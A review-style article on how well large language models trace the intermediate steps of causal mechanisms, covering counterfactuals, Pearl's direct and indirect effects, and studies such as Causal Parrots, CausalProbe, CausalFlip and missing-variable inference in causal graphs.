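# How well large language models trace the steps between a cause and its effect

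## What it means to trace a causal mechanism

A causal mechanism is the set of steps by which a cause produces its effect. For example, climate change causes flooding partly by bringing excessive rainfall, so the rainfall is part of the mechanism. A person can know that climate change causes floods without knowing this step. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text and are good at naming causes and their effects. Whether they can correctly fill in the steps between them is a separate question, and most of the research on it dates from 2025 and 2026.

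That research has not produced agreement. Some researchers think that models repeat causal patterns from their training text without tracing anything. Others find that models have knowledge of mechanisms that people can use. A third view is that an answer should earn credit only when something supports the steps leading to it, whatever the model knows. There is reason to expect models to have more trouble with the intermediate steps than with the cause and effect. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, the source of the flooding example, point out that speakers tend to leave out the steps of a causal claim, trusting listeners to supply them. The text that models learn from therefore often names a cause and its effect without explaining how one led to the other.

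### Causes, links and graphs

Many philosophers start from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that calling one event the cause of another means claiming that the second would not have occurred without the first. A claim like this, about what would have happened had things been different, is called a counterfactual. The simple version of the idea fails when something else would have produced the effect anyway. If heavy rain floods a street an hour before a failing dam would have, the rain caused the flood, even though the street would have flooded without it. Philosophers have refined the idea for about forty years, and the link between causes and counterfactuals has survived.

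An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside, rather than observing the value it already has. For example, umbrella sales rise before floods, so they can be used to predict floods. But banning umbrella sales would not prevent floods, because rain causes both. Intervening on a variable can therefore distinguish a cause from something that is only correlated with the effect.

A causal graph records such facts as a drawing, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the umbrella case two arrows leave "rainfall", one for "umbrella sales" and one for "flooding". In the climate case the arrows run in a line:

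climate change → excessive rainfall → flooding

This is a causal chain, a sequence in which each event causes the next. Each arrow is a link. Excessive rainfall is a mediator, a variable through which the cause produces some or all of its effect. Adding equations or probabilities to the arrows produces a causal model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that such a model yields predictions about interventions and determines which counterfactuals about the system are true.

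A mechanism usually includes more than one chain. Allein and colleagues note that one path from a climate cause to its effect may run through too much rain while another runs through drought. There is also no natural level of detail, since any link can be split into smaller ones. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, give the example of Mary, who was talking on her phone and crashed into a truck. The mechanism is that she was distracted and missed the red light. The phone call and the crash are in turn the mechanism behind the coarser statement that Mary's driving caused an accident, and the accident is the mechanism behind the delays on the motorway. Philosophers have offered stricter definitions. An early one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* credits to Stuart Glennan in 1996, requires a complex system whose parts interact according to direct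 causal laws. For testing language models, the looser sense of mediators and the links that join them is enough.

### Direct and indirect effects

A cause often reaches its effect by more than one route, and it then helps to know how much of the effect comes through each. The standard definitions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may have its own effect on the disease. The problem is to work out how much of the recovery comes from the drug itself and how much from the aspirin.

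Let X be the treatment, 1 if the patient receives it and 0 if not. Let M be the mediator, here the amount of aspirin, and Y the outcome. Write M(0) for the aspirin the patient would take without the drug and M(1) for the aspirin the patient would take with it. Then Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a patient who receives the drug but takes only as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. This is a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. With E standing for the average over all patients, the natural direct effect (NDE) and the natural indirect effect (NIE) are:

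NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The direct effect is the change in outcome from giving patients the drug while keeping their aspirin use at what it would be without the drug. The indirect effect is the change from withholding the drug but giving patients the aspirin they would have taken had they been on it. The total effect is the comparison a randomised trial makes between giving and withholding the drug, with aspirin use free to change. It equals E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], where Y is the outcome and M is aspirin use.

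A numerical example shows why the split matters. Suppose M = 2X and Y = 3M − 4X. X raises M, which raises Y, but X also lowers Y directly. There are four combinations to work out.

| X | M | Value of M | Y = 3M − 4X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as it would be with X = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | as it would be with X = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | as it would be with X = 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | as it would be with X = 1 | 2 | 6 |

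The total effect of X on Y is +2, which combines an indirect effect of +6 through M and a direct effect of −4. Anyone who knows the total effect can correctly say that X raises Y without knowing about M. But raising X from 0 to 1 while holding M fixed lowers Y by 4.

This cannot be inferred from the total effect, because two other systems have the same total of +2. In one, Y = 2X and M plays no part, so raising X by 1 with M held fixed still adds 2 to Y. In the other, M = 2X and Y = M, so the whole effect passes through M, and raising X with M held fixed leaves Y unchanged. All three systems have the same total effect, but when M is held fixed, the effects of X on Y are −4, +2 and 0. A person or model given only the total effect would have no basis for choosing among them.

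Opposed paths also occur outside made-up equations. Pearl takes an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which doctors suspect a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, so the pill reduces that risk by preventing pregnancy. The balance between the two effects depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant, and hence on factors such as whether they are married. Unlike the direct effect, which is a stable fact of biology, the total effect therefore does not carry over from one population to another.

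In the worked example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect (6 − 4 = 2) because the equations are linear. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the drug works only when there is aspirin in the body. Treatment cures this patient, so the total effect is a complete cure. The natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, and the two effects no longer add up to the total. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) restores the sum by measuring the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. Under that definition, the indirect effect through aspirin equals the total effect. When two causes work only in combination, the share of the effect assigned to each path depends partly on convention.

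Natural effects are also harder to measure than total ones. A trial can show what aspirin a treated patient takes, and it can show what aspirin an untreated patient takes, but no trial can observe the same patient at the same time in both conditions. Pearl showed what assumptions fill the gap. In the simplest case, where no hidden common causes connect the variables, the direct effect is:

NDE = Σ [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] × P(M = m | X = 0)

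with the sum running over every value m of the mediator. In words: at each level of aspirin, compare patients with and without the drug, then average the differences according to how common each level is among the untreated. If some unrecorded factor, such as the severity of the illness, affects both aspirin use and recovery, the formula gives the wrong answer. So scientists can be sure that X raises Y and remain quite unsure how. Anyone who grades a model's account of a mechanism against a "correct" one inherits that uncertainty.

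### How true links make a false chain

A causal chain can fail even when every link in it is sound. If A causes B and B causes C, A still may not cause C. *ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this happens.

Swimming in the sea causes people to swallow salt water, and swallowing salt water causes dehydration, but a swim does not dehydrate anyone. A swimmer swallows some tens of millilitres, while dehydration takes hundreds, or about ten times as much. The difference is easy to miss because both causal statements mention swallowing salt water without giving an amount. Xiong and colleagues call this a threshold effect, meaning that the later link needs a stronger cause than the earlier link supplies.

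The other failure is scene drift, in which a link holds only in a different setting from the rest of the chain. One of the English chains in the study runs from being tired at work to relaxing, to playing games, to a dispute, to being sent off with a red card. The third link comes from a sentence about two people quarrelling over a video game, which would not lead to a red card. The last link comes from a sentence about a footballer quarrelling with a referee. Another chain runs from sebum production to acne, to bacteria, to salmonellosis, but the bacteria involved in acne are not the ones that cause salmonellosis.

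Xiong and colleagues found such chains by following links through two large collections of cause-effect pairs that programs had extracted from text. They gathered 2,911 Chinese and 1,400 English chains of five events each. Three annotators read every chain and marked the first link at which it broke and why. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.78 for the Chinese chains and 0.76 for the English. Judging by the number of examples the researchers could build from the unbroken stretches, about 52% of the Chinese chains and 43% of the English ones had failed by the third of their four links. A program had joined these chains by matching words, and people explaining something they understand would presumably produce fewer broken ones.

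Whether language models do better depends on how they build a causal chain. A model that had learned causal pairs one at a time, and joined them wherever the wording matched, would produce these faults, and a reader who checked each link separately would find nothing wrong. Xiong and colleagues trained programs to spot the breaks, with modest success. BERT, a small language model from 2018, classified 69.2% of the English test examples correctly, and their own system, which added components for thresholds and scenes, reached 71.8%. These scores don't show how well current models would do, but the two faults can occur in a model of any age.

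### Why people ask for mechanisms

Psychologists have long known that people want more from an explanation than a correlation. An older theory held that people find causes by noticing covariation, the tendency of two things to occur together. In *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995) tested this theory in four experiments. In three of them, they gave participants an event to explain and looked at what information they wanted. Told that John had had an accident on Route 7, participants tended to ask whether he was drunk or whether something was wrong with the car. They seldom asked whether other people had also had accidents that night, although the covariation theory implies that they would want to know this.

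The fourth experiment, as Johnson and Ahn recount it, tested whether a mechanism persuades people only because it implies covariation. Learning that John cannot drive, for example, also tells people that he is more likely than most to crash. One group of participants rated how much covariation a statement such as "John does not know how to drive" implied. A new group then received either that statement or a purely statistical one of matching strength, that John is much more likely than others to have an accident. The new group attributed the accident to John far more readily when given the mechanism, so its effect did not come only from the covariation it implied.

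Knowing a mechanism gives people guidance when circumstances change, as well as conviction that the cause is real. The standard example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in nineteenth-century Vienna. About 10% of the mothers who gave birth in his hospital's First Clinic died of fever, against fewer than 4% in the Second. Expectant mothers had already concluded that the First Clinic was causing the deaths, and they begged for a place in the Second. Semmelweis discovered that doctors in the First Clinic came from autopsies with material from corpses on their hands, while the Second was staffed by midwives, who performed no autopsies. Having the doctors wash their hands saved lives, which moving them to another building would not have done.

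*Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (2022) reports five experiments with 1,730 participants on invented relationships, such as one between raising twins and detecting tsunamis early. The strength of the correlation mattered more when participants judged how strongly one thing caused another than when they judged how good an explanation was. The opposite was true of a full mechanism, which also gave them better support for extending the relationship to distant cases.

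People like mechanistic explanations but often don't know the mechanisms themselves. *Causal reasoning without mechanism* cites findings that even experienced cyclists cannot reliably draw what makes a bicycle work, and that people who try to explain a ballpoint pen find they understand it less well than they thought. It would therefore be unfair to fault a language model for gaps that most people share, but it would also be unwise to assume that a persuasive causal chain is correct. Johnson and Ahn mention a trial in which duct tape removed 85% of warts, against 60% for freezing. People doubt this result until they hear that the tape irritates the skin, which activates the immune system, which kills the virus. A fluent writer can produce an equally convincing explanation for a false result.

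### Four kinds of test

Researchers have to score a model's intermediate steps separately from the cause and effect to find out whether it gets both right. Endpoint accuracy is how often the model gets the cause or the effect right, regardless of the steps it gives. Path accuracy is how well its intermediate steps match those known or shown to have occurred. The reference path is the mechanism that counts as correct in a test. There are four kinds of tests.

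The most open task is for the model to write the whole chain itself. The researcher supplies a cause and an effect, such as "climate change" and "flooding", and requests the steps in between, as Allein and colleagues did with nine models. The prompt contains no steps to copy, so the model must rely on what it learned in training. The answers are hard to mark because many different chains may be correct.

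In a narrower test, the researcher removes one mediator from a chain and asks the model to supply it. The answers are easy to mark but also easier to guess. "Rainfall" appears with "flooding" in many kinds of text, so a model could supply "rainfall" from that association alone.

A researcher can also change a link and have the model predict what follows. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to what people want mechanisms for. For example, if a city builds drains large enough to carry off any rain, whether climate change still floods it depends on whether another path remains, such as a rising sea. Holding M fixed in the worked example is a test of this kind, and a model that had learned only the total effect would get the sign wrong.

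Finally, the researcher can provide evidence about a particular case, such as measurements or the records of a failed computer system, and have the model reconstruct the sequence of events. The model can use general knowledge to identify possible sequences, but only the evidence can establish which one occurred.

Tests thus differ in how much they depend on stored knowledge, and a good score on one kind may not carry over to another. *CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025) placed models in an invented world of geometric shapes, where nothing they had read about the shapes would help. In this world, one shape's movement may set another moving. A model could push a shape or hold it still, observe what happened, and then answer a question such as whether the triangle's moving causes the square to move. On 84 cases with two or three shapes, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B answered 95.2% correctly and GPT-4o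 90.4%. With four to seven shapes, GPT-4o's accuracy declined until it was below chance. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The design has a limitation whichever model is tested. Because the final answer is yes or no, a model can correctly say that the triangle moves the square without ever naming the circle that links them.

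## The case that models match causal patterns without tracing mechanisms

Some researchers accept that models answer many causal questions correctly but think they do so only by repeating learned patterns. They argue that text pairs causes with effects far more often than it explains the steps between them, so a model can learn the pairing alone and give the right answer without understanding the mechanism. If so, models should fail on questions that depart from the patterns they have learned.

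### What writers leave out

Reporting bias is the gap between what happens and what people write down. A standard example, which *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) repeats, is that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because nobody needs to be told that people breathe. The bias also affects what people write about causes and effects. *iReason* (2021) points out that writers rarely mention that washing a car makes it clean. Allein and colleagues also count the steps missing from causal claims as reporting bias, and add that text on a polarised subject such as climate change is full of invalid and conflicting causal claims.

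It is uncertain how much reporting bias harms large models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom mention. Small models were already known to exaggerate the bias, but the results suggested that very large ones could overcome some of it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models generalise beyond the bias to some extent but still reflect their training text. Reporting bias also makes mechanisms rarer in text, but textbooks still spell out many of them.

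The bias matters more if models depend on how often a fact appears in their training text. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, using OLMo-7b-Instruct and BLOOM-7b1, two small models with public training text. In OLMo's training text, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times. Both models tended to do better on causal relations that appeared more often in their training text.

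Well-known facts might be easier for models for reasons other than how often they appear in training data, so Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment. They made up 100 causal relations between non-words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose with each increase. This shows that a model can learn a causal link with no mechanism behind it, since there are no steps between two non-words to learn. It does not prove that models merely recite, because a student would also do better on facts they had read more often.

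### Causal parrots

The best-known statement of this view is *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), which starts from a puzzle. Models often answer causal questions correctly, even though a model that only reads text performs no interventions. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observations without causal assumptions cannot settle what would happen under an intervention, so it seems that no amount of reading should let a model answer these questions.

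"Causal Parrots" (Zečević et al., 2023) argues that the text models are trained on already contains the causal assumptions. A scientist could work out that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, but the fact is also in Wikipedia. A model trained on the article can learn which answer goes with a question about altitude and temperature. The model has then learned a correlation between pieces of text, even though the fact itself is causal.

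One of their examples shows what the text adds. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth raises both. Let X be 1 if a country eats a lot of chocolate and Y be 1 if it has many laureates. Toss three fair coins, one for wealth, one for chocolate and one for laureates. X is 1 if the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and Y is 1 if the wealth and laureate coins both do. Then:

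P(Y = 1) = 1/4

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4

The second line is the chance of many laureates in a country that happens to eat a lot of chocolate. It is higher because such a country must be rich. The third line is the chance if someone makes the country eat a lot of chocolate, so its consumption is not evidence of wealth. Data on X and Y cannot show whether the third line equals 1/2 or 1/4, because chocolate might produce laureates. But someone who reads the sentence "wealth causes both, and chocolate does not cause laureates" can pick 1/4 without running an experiment. Zečević and colleagues call a causal model that generates such statements a meta structural causal model (meta SCM). Its variables are facts about another causal model, so observing them is enough to answer questions about interventions in that other model.

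They conjecture that this accounts for all of a language model's causal successes, and that a correct answer appears only when the training text contained the fact and giving it was the best way to reduce the model's training error. A model could learn any causal fact that people state in this way, including the steps of a mechanism. It could not infer an unstated causal fact from measurements, and it would learn false statements as readily as true ones. Its facts would not need to fit together either. A model could take "climate change causes flooding" from one page and "heavy rain causes flooding" from another without the first depending on the second.

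The conjecture remains unproved. A proof would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training text and showing that causal facts are the answers that best reduce training error. Zečević and colleagues consider both tasks infeasible or "fiendishly difficult". They tested only whether models give causal facts as answers, mostly with models from 2020 to 2022.

Some of their results fit the conjecture poorly. They gave models chains of statements such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 such questions correctly, and GPT-4, from 2023, answered all 20 correctly. The researchers warn that GPT-4 may have seen these questions in training. But they also tried chains that used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", which were unlikely to have appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 got all six right while GPT-3 got none.

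A defender can reply that GPT-4 had learned a more abstract pattern: if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. That may be true, but applying a general rule to new terms is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, and if every rule counts as a pattern, no result could be evidence against the view. The view is testable only if its defenders specify which patterns models are limited to. The obvious candidate is pairings of particular causes with particular effects.

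### Lower scores on newer text

If models recite what they learned in training, they should do worse on events that happened later. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on four models with training data ending between September 2021 and August 2023. They distinguish level 1 reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge stored in the model or given in the prompt, from level 2, which deduces causal knowledge, including some that is new to the model. They argue that models manage only level 1, partly because they learn to predict each word from the words before it, and word order need not match causal order. For example, "The school closed because it rained" puts the effect first. A model that inferred causes from word order would be using a position heuristic, which Allein and colleagues tested for in their climate chains.

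Their test, CausalProbe 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January and April 2024. Each question comes with a short background passage. The hard version adds false cause-effect pairs designed to mislead. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on this test and three earlier ones.

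| Test | Origin of the text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | before 2011 | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | before 2020 | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| CausalNet | generated by ChatGPT | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | news from 2024 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | news from 2024 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

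Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four, fell from 99.1% on the oldest test to 69.2% on the hard news questions. Flawed questions explain little of this drop. Chi and colleagues gave each of 260 hard questions to three volunteers, and at least two of the three answered correctly on 232. Claude 3 Opus scored only 73.3% on those 232.

The age of the text does not explain the whole pattern. Three of the four models did clearly better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although CausalNet is newer. The easy and hard news questions come from the same articles, so they are equally new, yet every model did worse on the hard ones. Chi and colleagues also used a statistical method to check whether the two Llama models had seen the text before. It assumes that unfamiliar text contains more words to which a model assigns low probability. By that measure, the news questions seemed more familiar to the models than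 COPA did, even though they are newer. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new, but they cannot show that the questions were as easy as the old ones. All the questions concern a single cause and a single effect, and the researchers explicitly exclude mediators, so the scores measure accuracy on the endpoints and do not directly measure whether models trace the mechanism between them.

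Causal graphs provide a more direct test of memorisation. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave models the name of a standard dataset and a list of its variables. A model reproduced every arrow in three small, widely used graphs, but none of the correct arrows in four graphs from more recent science. When a model had to build a graph by working through the variables, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on one of the old graphs and 0.54 on a new one of similar size about Alzheimer's disease.

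That result seems to strongly support the view that models repeat causal claims from their training text. But on a new graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, nine of every ten causal links the model proposed were correct, although it found fewer than half of the true ones. The model had not memorised the graph, but it may have known many of the individual links from older medical text. *DMCD* (2026), which describes another system that uses a language model to build causal graphs, also found no evidence that the system relied on memorised graphs, but this doesn't rule out memorised links either.

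Srivastava and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo, which was released after the new graphs appeared. It scored about the same as the earlier models, doing better on Alzheimer's and slightly worse on COVID-19. The researchers suggest that the graphs were too rare in its training text for it to memorise them. The new graphs may also be harder. The five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that two of them accepted.

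### Similar questions with opposite answers

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) presents a test designed so that models would fail if they answered by matching similar questions. For example, one question asks whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. Another asks whether the monsoon will cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. The two questions mention the same events in similar words. One goes into the training set and the other into the test set, so a model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would get the test question wrong.

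A model might still learn that the answer to "during the monsoon" questions is always no. To prevent this, half the pairs use events that reverse the answers. For example, typing practice still improves typing speed during city budget week, and budget week causes neither the practice nor the speed. Wang and colleagues also varied the phrasing, using both questions and statements.

The test has three sets. In the first, one cause, such as the monsoon, produces two effects. In the second, two causes share an effect. The third consists of chains in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. Its questions come in pairs, one on whether X directly causes Z (no) and the other on whether X increases Y, which in turn increases Z (yes).

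The researchers tested only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and compared the original with three further-trained versions. The first was trained on answers alone, and the second on written reasoning steps followed by the answer. For the third, they gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the steps, hoping it would learn to reason internally. Each test set had 1,000 questions, and the table gives the percentage correct.

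| Further training | Common cause | Chain | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| Visible reasoning steps | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| Steps gradually removed | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Training on answers alone barely helped, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model was relying on similarity in meaning. But a model that copied the answer to the matching question would have scored close to zero, and the actual scores were between 52% and 66%. The result is consistent with a model that learned little at all from the answers.

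Visible reasoning steps helped a lot on two of the sets but much less on chains, the set most relevant to mechanisms. It is also unclear what the model learned from these steps, because they were stock phrases, such as one stating that no causal path runs from X to Y, followed immediately by the answer. A model could learn to choose the right phrase without tracing anything, and the test scored only the final yes or no. The questions also did not supply the causal graph, so a model could fail because it didn't know enough about the events.

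In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model with visible steps and 9 points for the one whose steps they had gradually removed. On chains, the model with visible steps dropped to 54.7%, worse than the original model with no further training. This is good evidence that this model does not reason robustly, though it has only three billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

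### Separating the explanations

When a model does worse on new or reworded questions, it may be matching patterns that no longer fit. It may also lack a fact it needs, or the questions may be harder for any reader. The studies above mostly cannot distinguish between these explanations, but further tests could.

If accuracy falls on the new questions because the model lacks knowledge, adding the missing facts to the prompt should restore it, provided the model uses them rather than its stored knowledge. If the new questions are harder, accuracy should fall just as much on questions about old events written in the same style and at the same length. Chi and colleagues could have tested this second explanation by writing questions from news articles that predate the models' training.

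Testing for pattern matching requires a different test, one that changes a link but keeps the cause, the effect and the overall relationship between them the same. The three systems in the earlier worked example would work because X has the same total effect on Y in all of them, but a different effect in each when M is held fixed. A researcher could describe each system in words, with invented names for the variables, and check that the model understands every link and can do the arithmetic. The researcher would then ask how raising X affects Y when M is held fixed. A model that had learned only to match "X raises Y" would predict a rise for all three systems. A model that answered correctly for many such systems would be using the links, at least when the prompt supplies them. To test whether it can do the same from stored knowledge, the researcher would have to leave the links out of the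 prompt and ask about a real mechanism, as in the earlier example of the city with large drains.

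## The case that models hold usable knowledge of mechanisms

Other researchers think that models hold knowledge of many mechanisms, and that tests with poor questions or poor marking miss some of it. This knowledge can be useful even if models discovered none of it. For example, a model that had learned from textbooks how smoking damages the lungs could help someone who had never read them. Even the causal parrots account allows for such knowledge. The two sides disagree over whether a model can use it to answer a question that its training text did not.

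In an early study, *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models only the names of variables and asked which caused which. Programs that search for causes usually work from measurements, but the models beat the previous best results on this task. Naming which of two variables causes the other, however, reveals nothing about the steps between them. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), reports that GPT models also outperformed earlier methods on questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) thought that models could answer from existing causal knowledge, like a panel of experts from different fields, but could not yet discover new knowledge or make precise high-stakes decisions.

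### Filling gaps in known graphs

Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz tested those steps more directly in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs* (2024). They removed one or more variables from existing causal graphs and asked models what was missing. Their revised study, *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2025), used eight graphs of five to 37 variables, on subjects such as lung disease, car insurance and intensive care. They described each graph in sentences, one per arrow, with a letter in place of the missing variable. They set four tasks and tested seven models, the strongest of which were GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024).

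| Task | Variables removed | What the model does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options | 1 | Chooses from a list whose wrong options have nothing to do with the graph | 120 |
| Relevant option | 2 | Chooses from a list that also contains the other missing variable | over 3,800 |
| Open question | 1 | Makes five suggestions of its own | 120 |
| Several mediators | 1 to 10 | Suggests the missing mediators one at a time | over 140 |

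Success on the easiest task is weak evidence that a model knows the mechanism. The wrong options were weather, book sales and movie ratings, so a model could complete a graph about lung disease by picking the only medical option. GPT-4 got perfect scores on most graphs, but the researchers suspect that the models partly relied on this shortcut.

The second task makes the shortcut less useful, because two of the five options come from the same graph. In one question, both "visited Asia" and "positive X-ray" were missing, and the model had to pick the one that causes tuberculosis. GPT-4 and GPT-4o usually chose correctly and rarely picked the other missing variable. Smaller models did well on simple graphs but poorly on the 37-variable one.

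In the open task, only the best of a model's five suggestions counted. A program measured how similar that suggestion was in meaning to the missing variable, and GPT-4 separately rated the match out of ten. On GPT-4's ratings, rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4o averaged 0.76 and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.55. The similarity program scored more harshly. It gave "shortness of breath" only 0.57 out of 1 as a match for "dyspnoea", the medical term for the same thing, while GPT-4 gave it 9.5 out of 10.

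Sheth and colleagues compared results by the missing variable's place in the graph. In the graph, a source has no causes, a sink has no effects, and a collider has at least two causes. On average, models did better at proposing mediators and colliders than sources and sinks. Results for common causes were mixed, with GPT-4o rated 0.95 on a graph of protein signalling but 0.70 on the intensive care graph.

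The result for mediators is surprising, because reporting bias would lead one to expect models to know the two ends of a chain best.

In the last task, researchers removed up to ten mediators between a cause and an effect. The model proposed one, the researchers added it to the graph, and the model proposed the next. GPT-4o's similarity scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across four graphs, about as high as when only one variable was missing. Asking for one mediator at a time worked better than asking for all at once. On the insurance graph, for example, GPT-4 scored 0.52 with the first method and 0.45 with the second.

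The researchers also tested whether the order mattered. They ranked each mediator by the size of its indirect effect divided by the direct effect, ignoring signs:

influence = |NIE / NDE|

In the earlier worked example, where the indirect effect was +6 and the direct effect −4, M would score 1.5. A drawback of using this ratio to measure importance is that it is undefined when the whole effect passes through the mediator, because the direct effect is then zero. Starting with the most influential mediators usually improved the later suggestions, though it made them slightly worse for GPT-4 on the intensive care graph.

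### What a mediator's neighbours give away

A mediator always has a known cause and a known effect as neighbours, while a source or sink may have only one neighbour. In the smallest graph, pollution, smoking, X-ray results and dyspnoea each connect only to lung cancer. Removing lung cancer therefore leaves four clues to what is missing, while removing any other variable leaves one. Sheth and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of neighbours, so mediators may score higher largely because they have more neighbours. A fairer comparison would match mediators with sources and sinks that have the same number of neighbours.

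Some neighbouring variables include the answer in their descriptions. In one open question, the missing variable, X, was lung cancer. The prompt stated that X causes "individual has either tuberculosis or lung cancer" and listed tuberculosis separately. The model's first suggestion was lung cancer, which it could have copied from the prompt.

Other questions have several reasonable answers but only one reference answer. When the missing variable was a cause of tuberculosis, the model suggested HIV, chronic respiratory conditions, pneumonia, asbestos and silicosis. The reference answer was a visit to Asia. HIV and silicosis do make people more vulnerable to tuberculosis, so the model gave relevant causes but not the one in the graph. Far more things can cause a disease than can both result from smoking and cause breathlessness. A variable at the start of a causal chain would therefore be harder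 to guess than one in the middle, even if the model had equal knowledge of both.

Memorised graphs explain some of the success but probably not most of it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could name all the variables in six of the eight graphs. They could name only about half of those in a recent Alzheimer's graph and could not reproduce the list for a graph about the legal system. Yet GPT-4o's ratings on those two graphs, 0.91 and 0.80, were among its highest, while its rating on the insurance graph, whose variables it could name, was only 0.58. GPT-4 could make some use of memorised graphs, since it improved on most graphs when the prompt named the public collection they came from.

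None of this shows that the models reasoned from the arrows. Sheth and colleagues use "reasoning" loosely, following Kıcıman and colleagues, to mean producing plausible hypotheses from a partial graph. "Bronchitis" probably often appears near both "smoking" and "dyspnoea" in text, and a model could suggest it for that reason alone. Reversing an arrow would be a good test. Bronchitis is a sensible answer if smoking causes X and X causes dyspnoea, but if X causes both smoking and dyspnoea, bronchitis is wrong and anxiety is a better answer. A model that gave the same answer to both questions would be relying on association.

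A list of five candidates that contains a good mediator is useful to a scientist deciding what to measure, however the model produced it. But the scientist still has to recognise the good one. The researchers picked out the best suggestion by comparing all five with the known answer, which nobody has for a new problem. They expect experts to supervise the models, because models are poor at judging how plausible their own suggestions are.

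### Information that the answer does not show

A model can also fail to express something it has worked out. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for such cases using CLadder, a 2023 set of yes-or-no causal questions. Each question describes a small world and its causal links. Some of these worlds agree with common sense, some contradict it, and some use invented words.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) includes a question with invented variable names. Rixq affects zuph, zuph affects xevu, and no other variables are involved. The probability of xevu is 48% without rixq and 36% with it. Does rixq negatively affect xevu through zuph? The answer is yes, because rixq affects xevu only through zuph, so that path accounts for the whole drop of 12 percentage points.

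Ding and Zhang focused on 80 questions that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. As a model processes a question, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called its hidden state. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the correct answer from the hidden state at the end of the question, using only questions that agree with common sense. They did not change the language models, which were open models from around 2024 (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B).

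In every model, the probe recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were correct between 35% and 52.5% of the time, and the gap did not close as the models got larger. The researchers conclude that the hidden state contains the causal direction given in the question, but the answer follows common sense instead.

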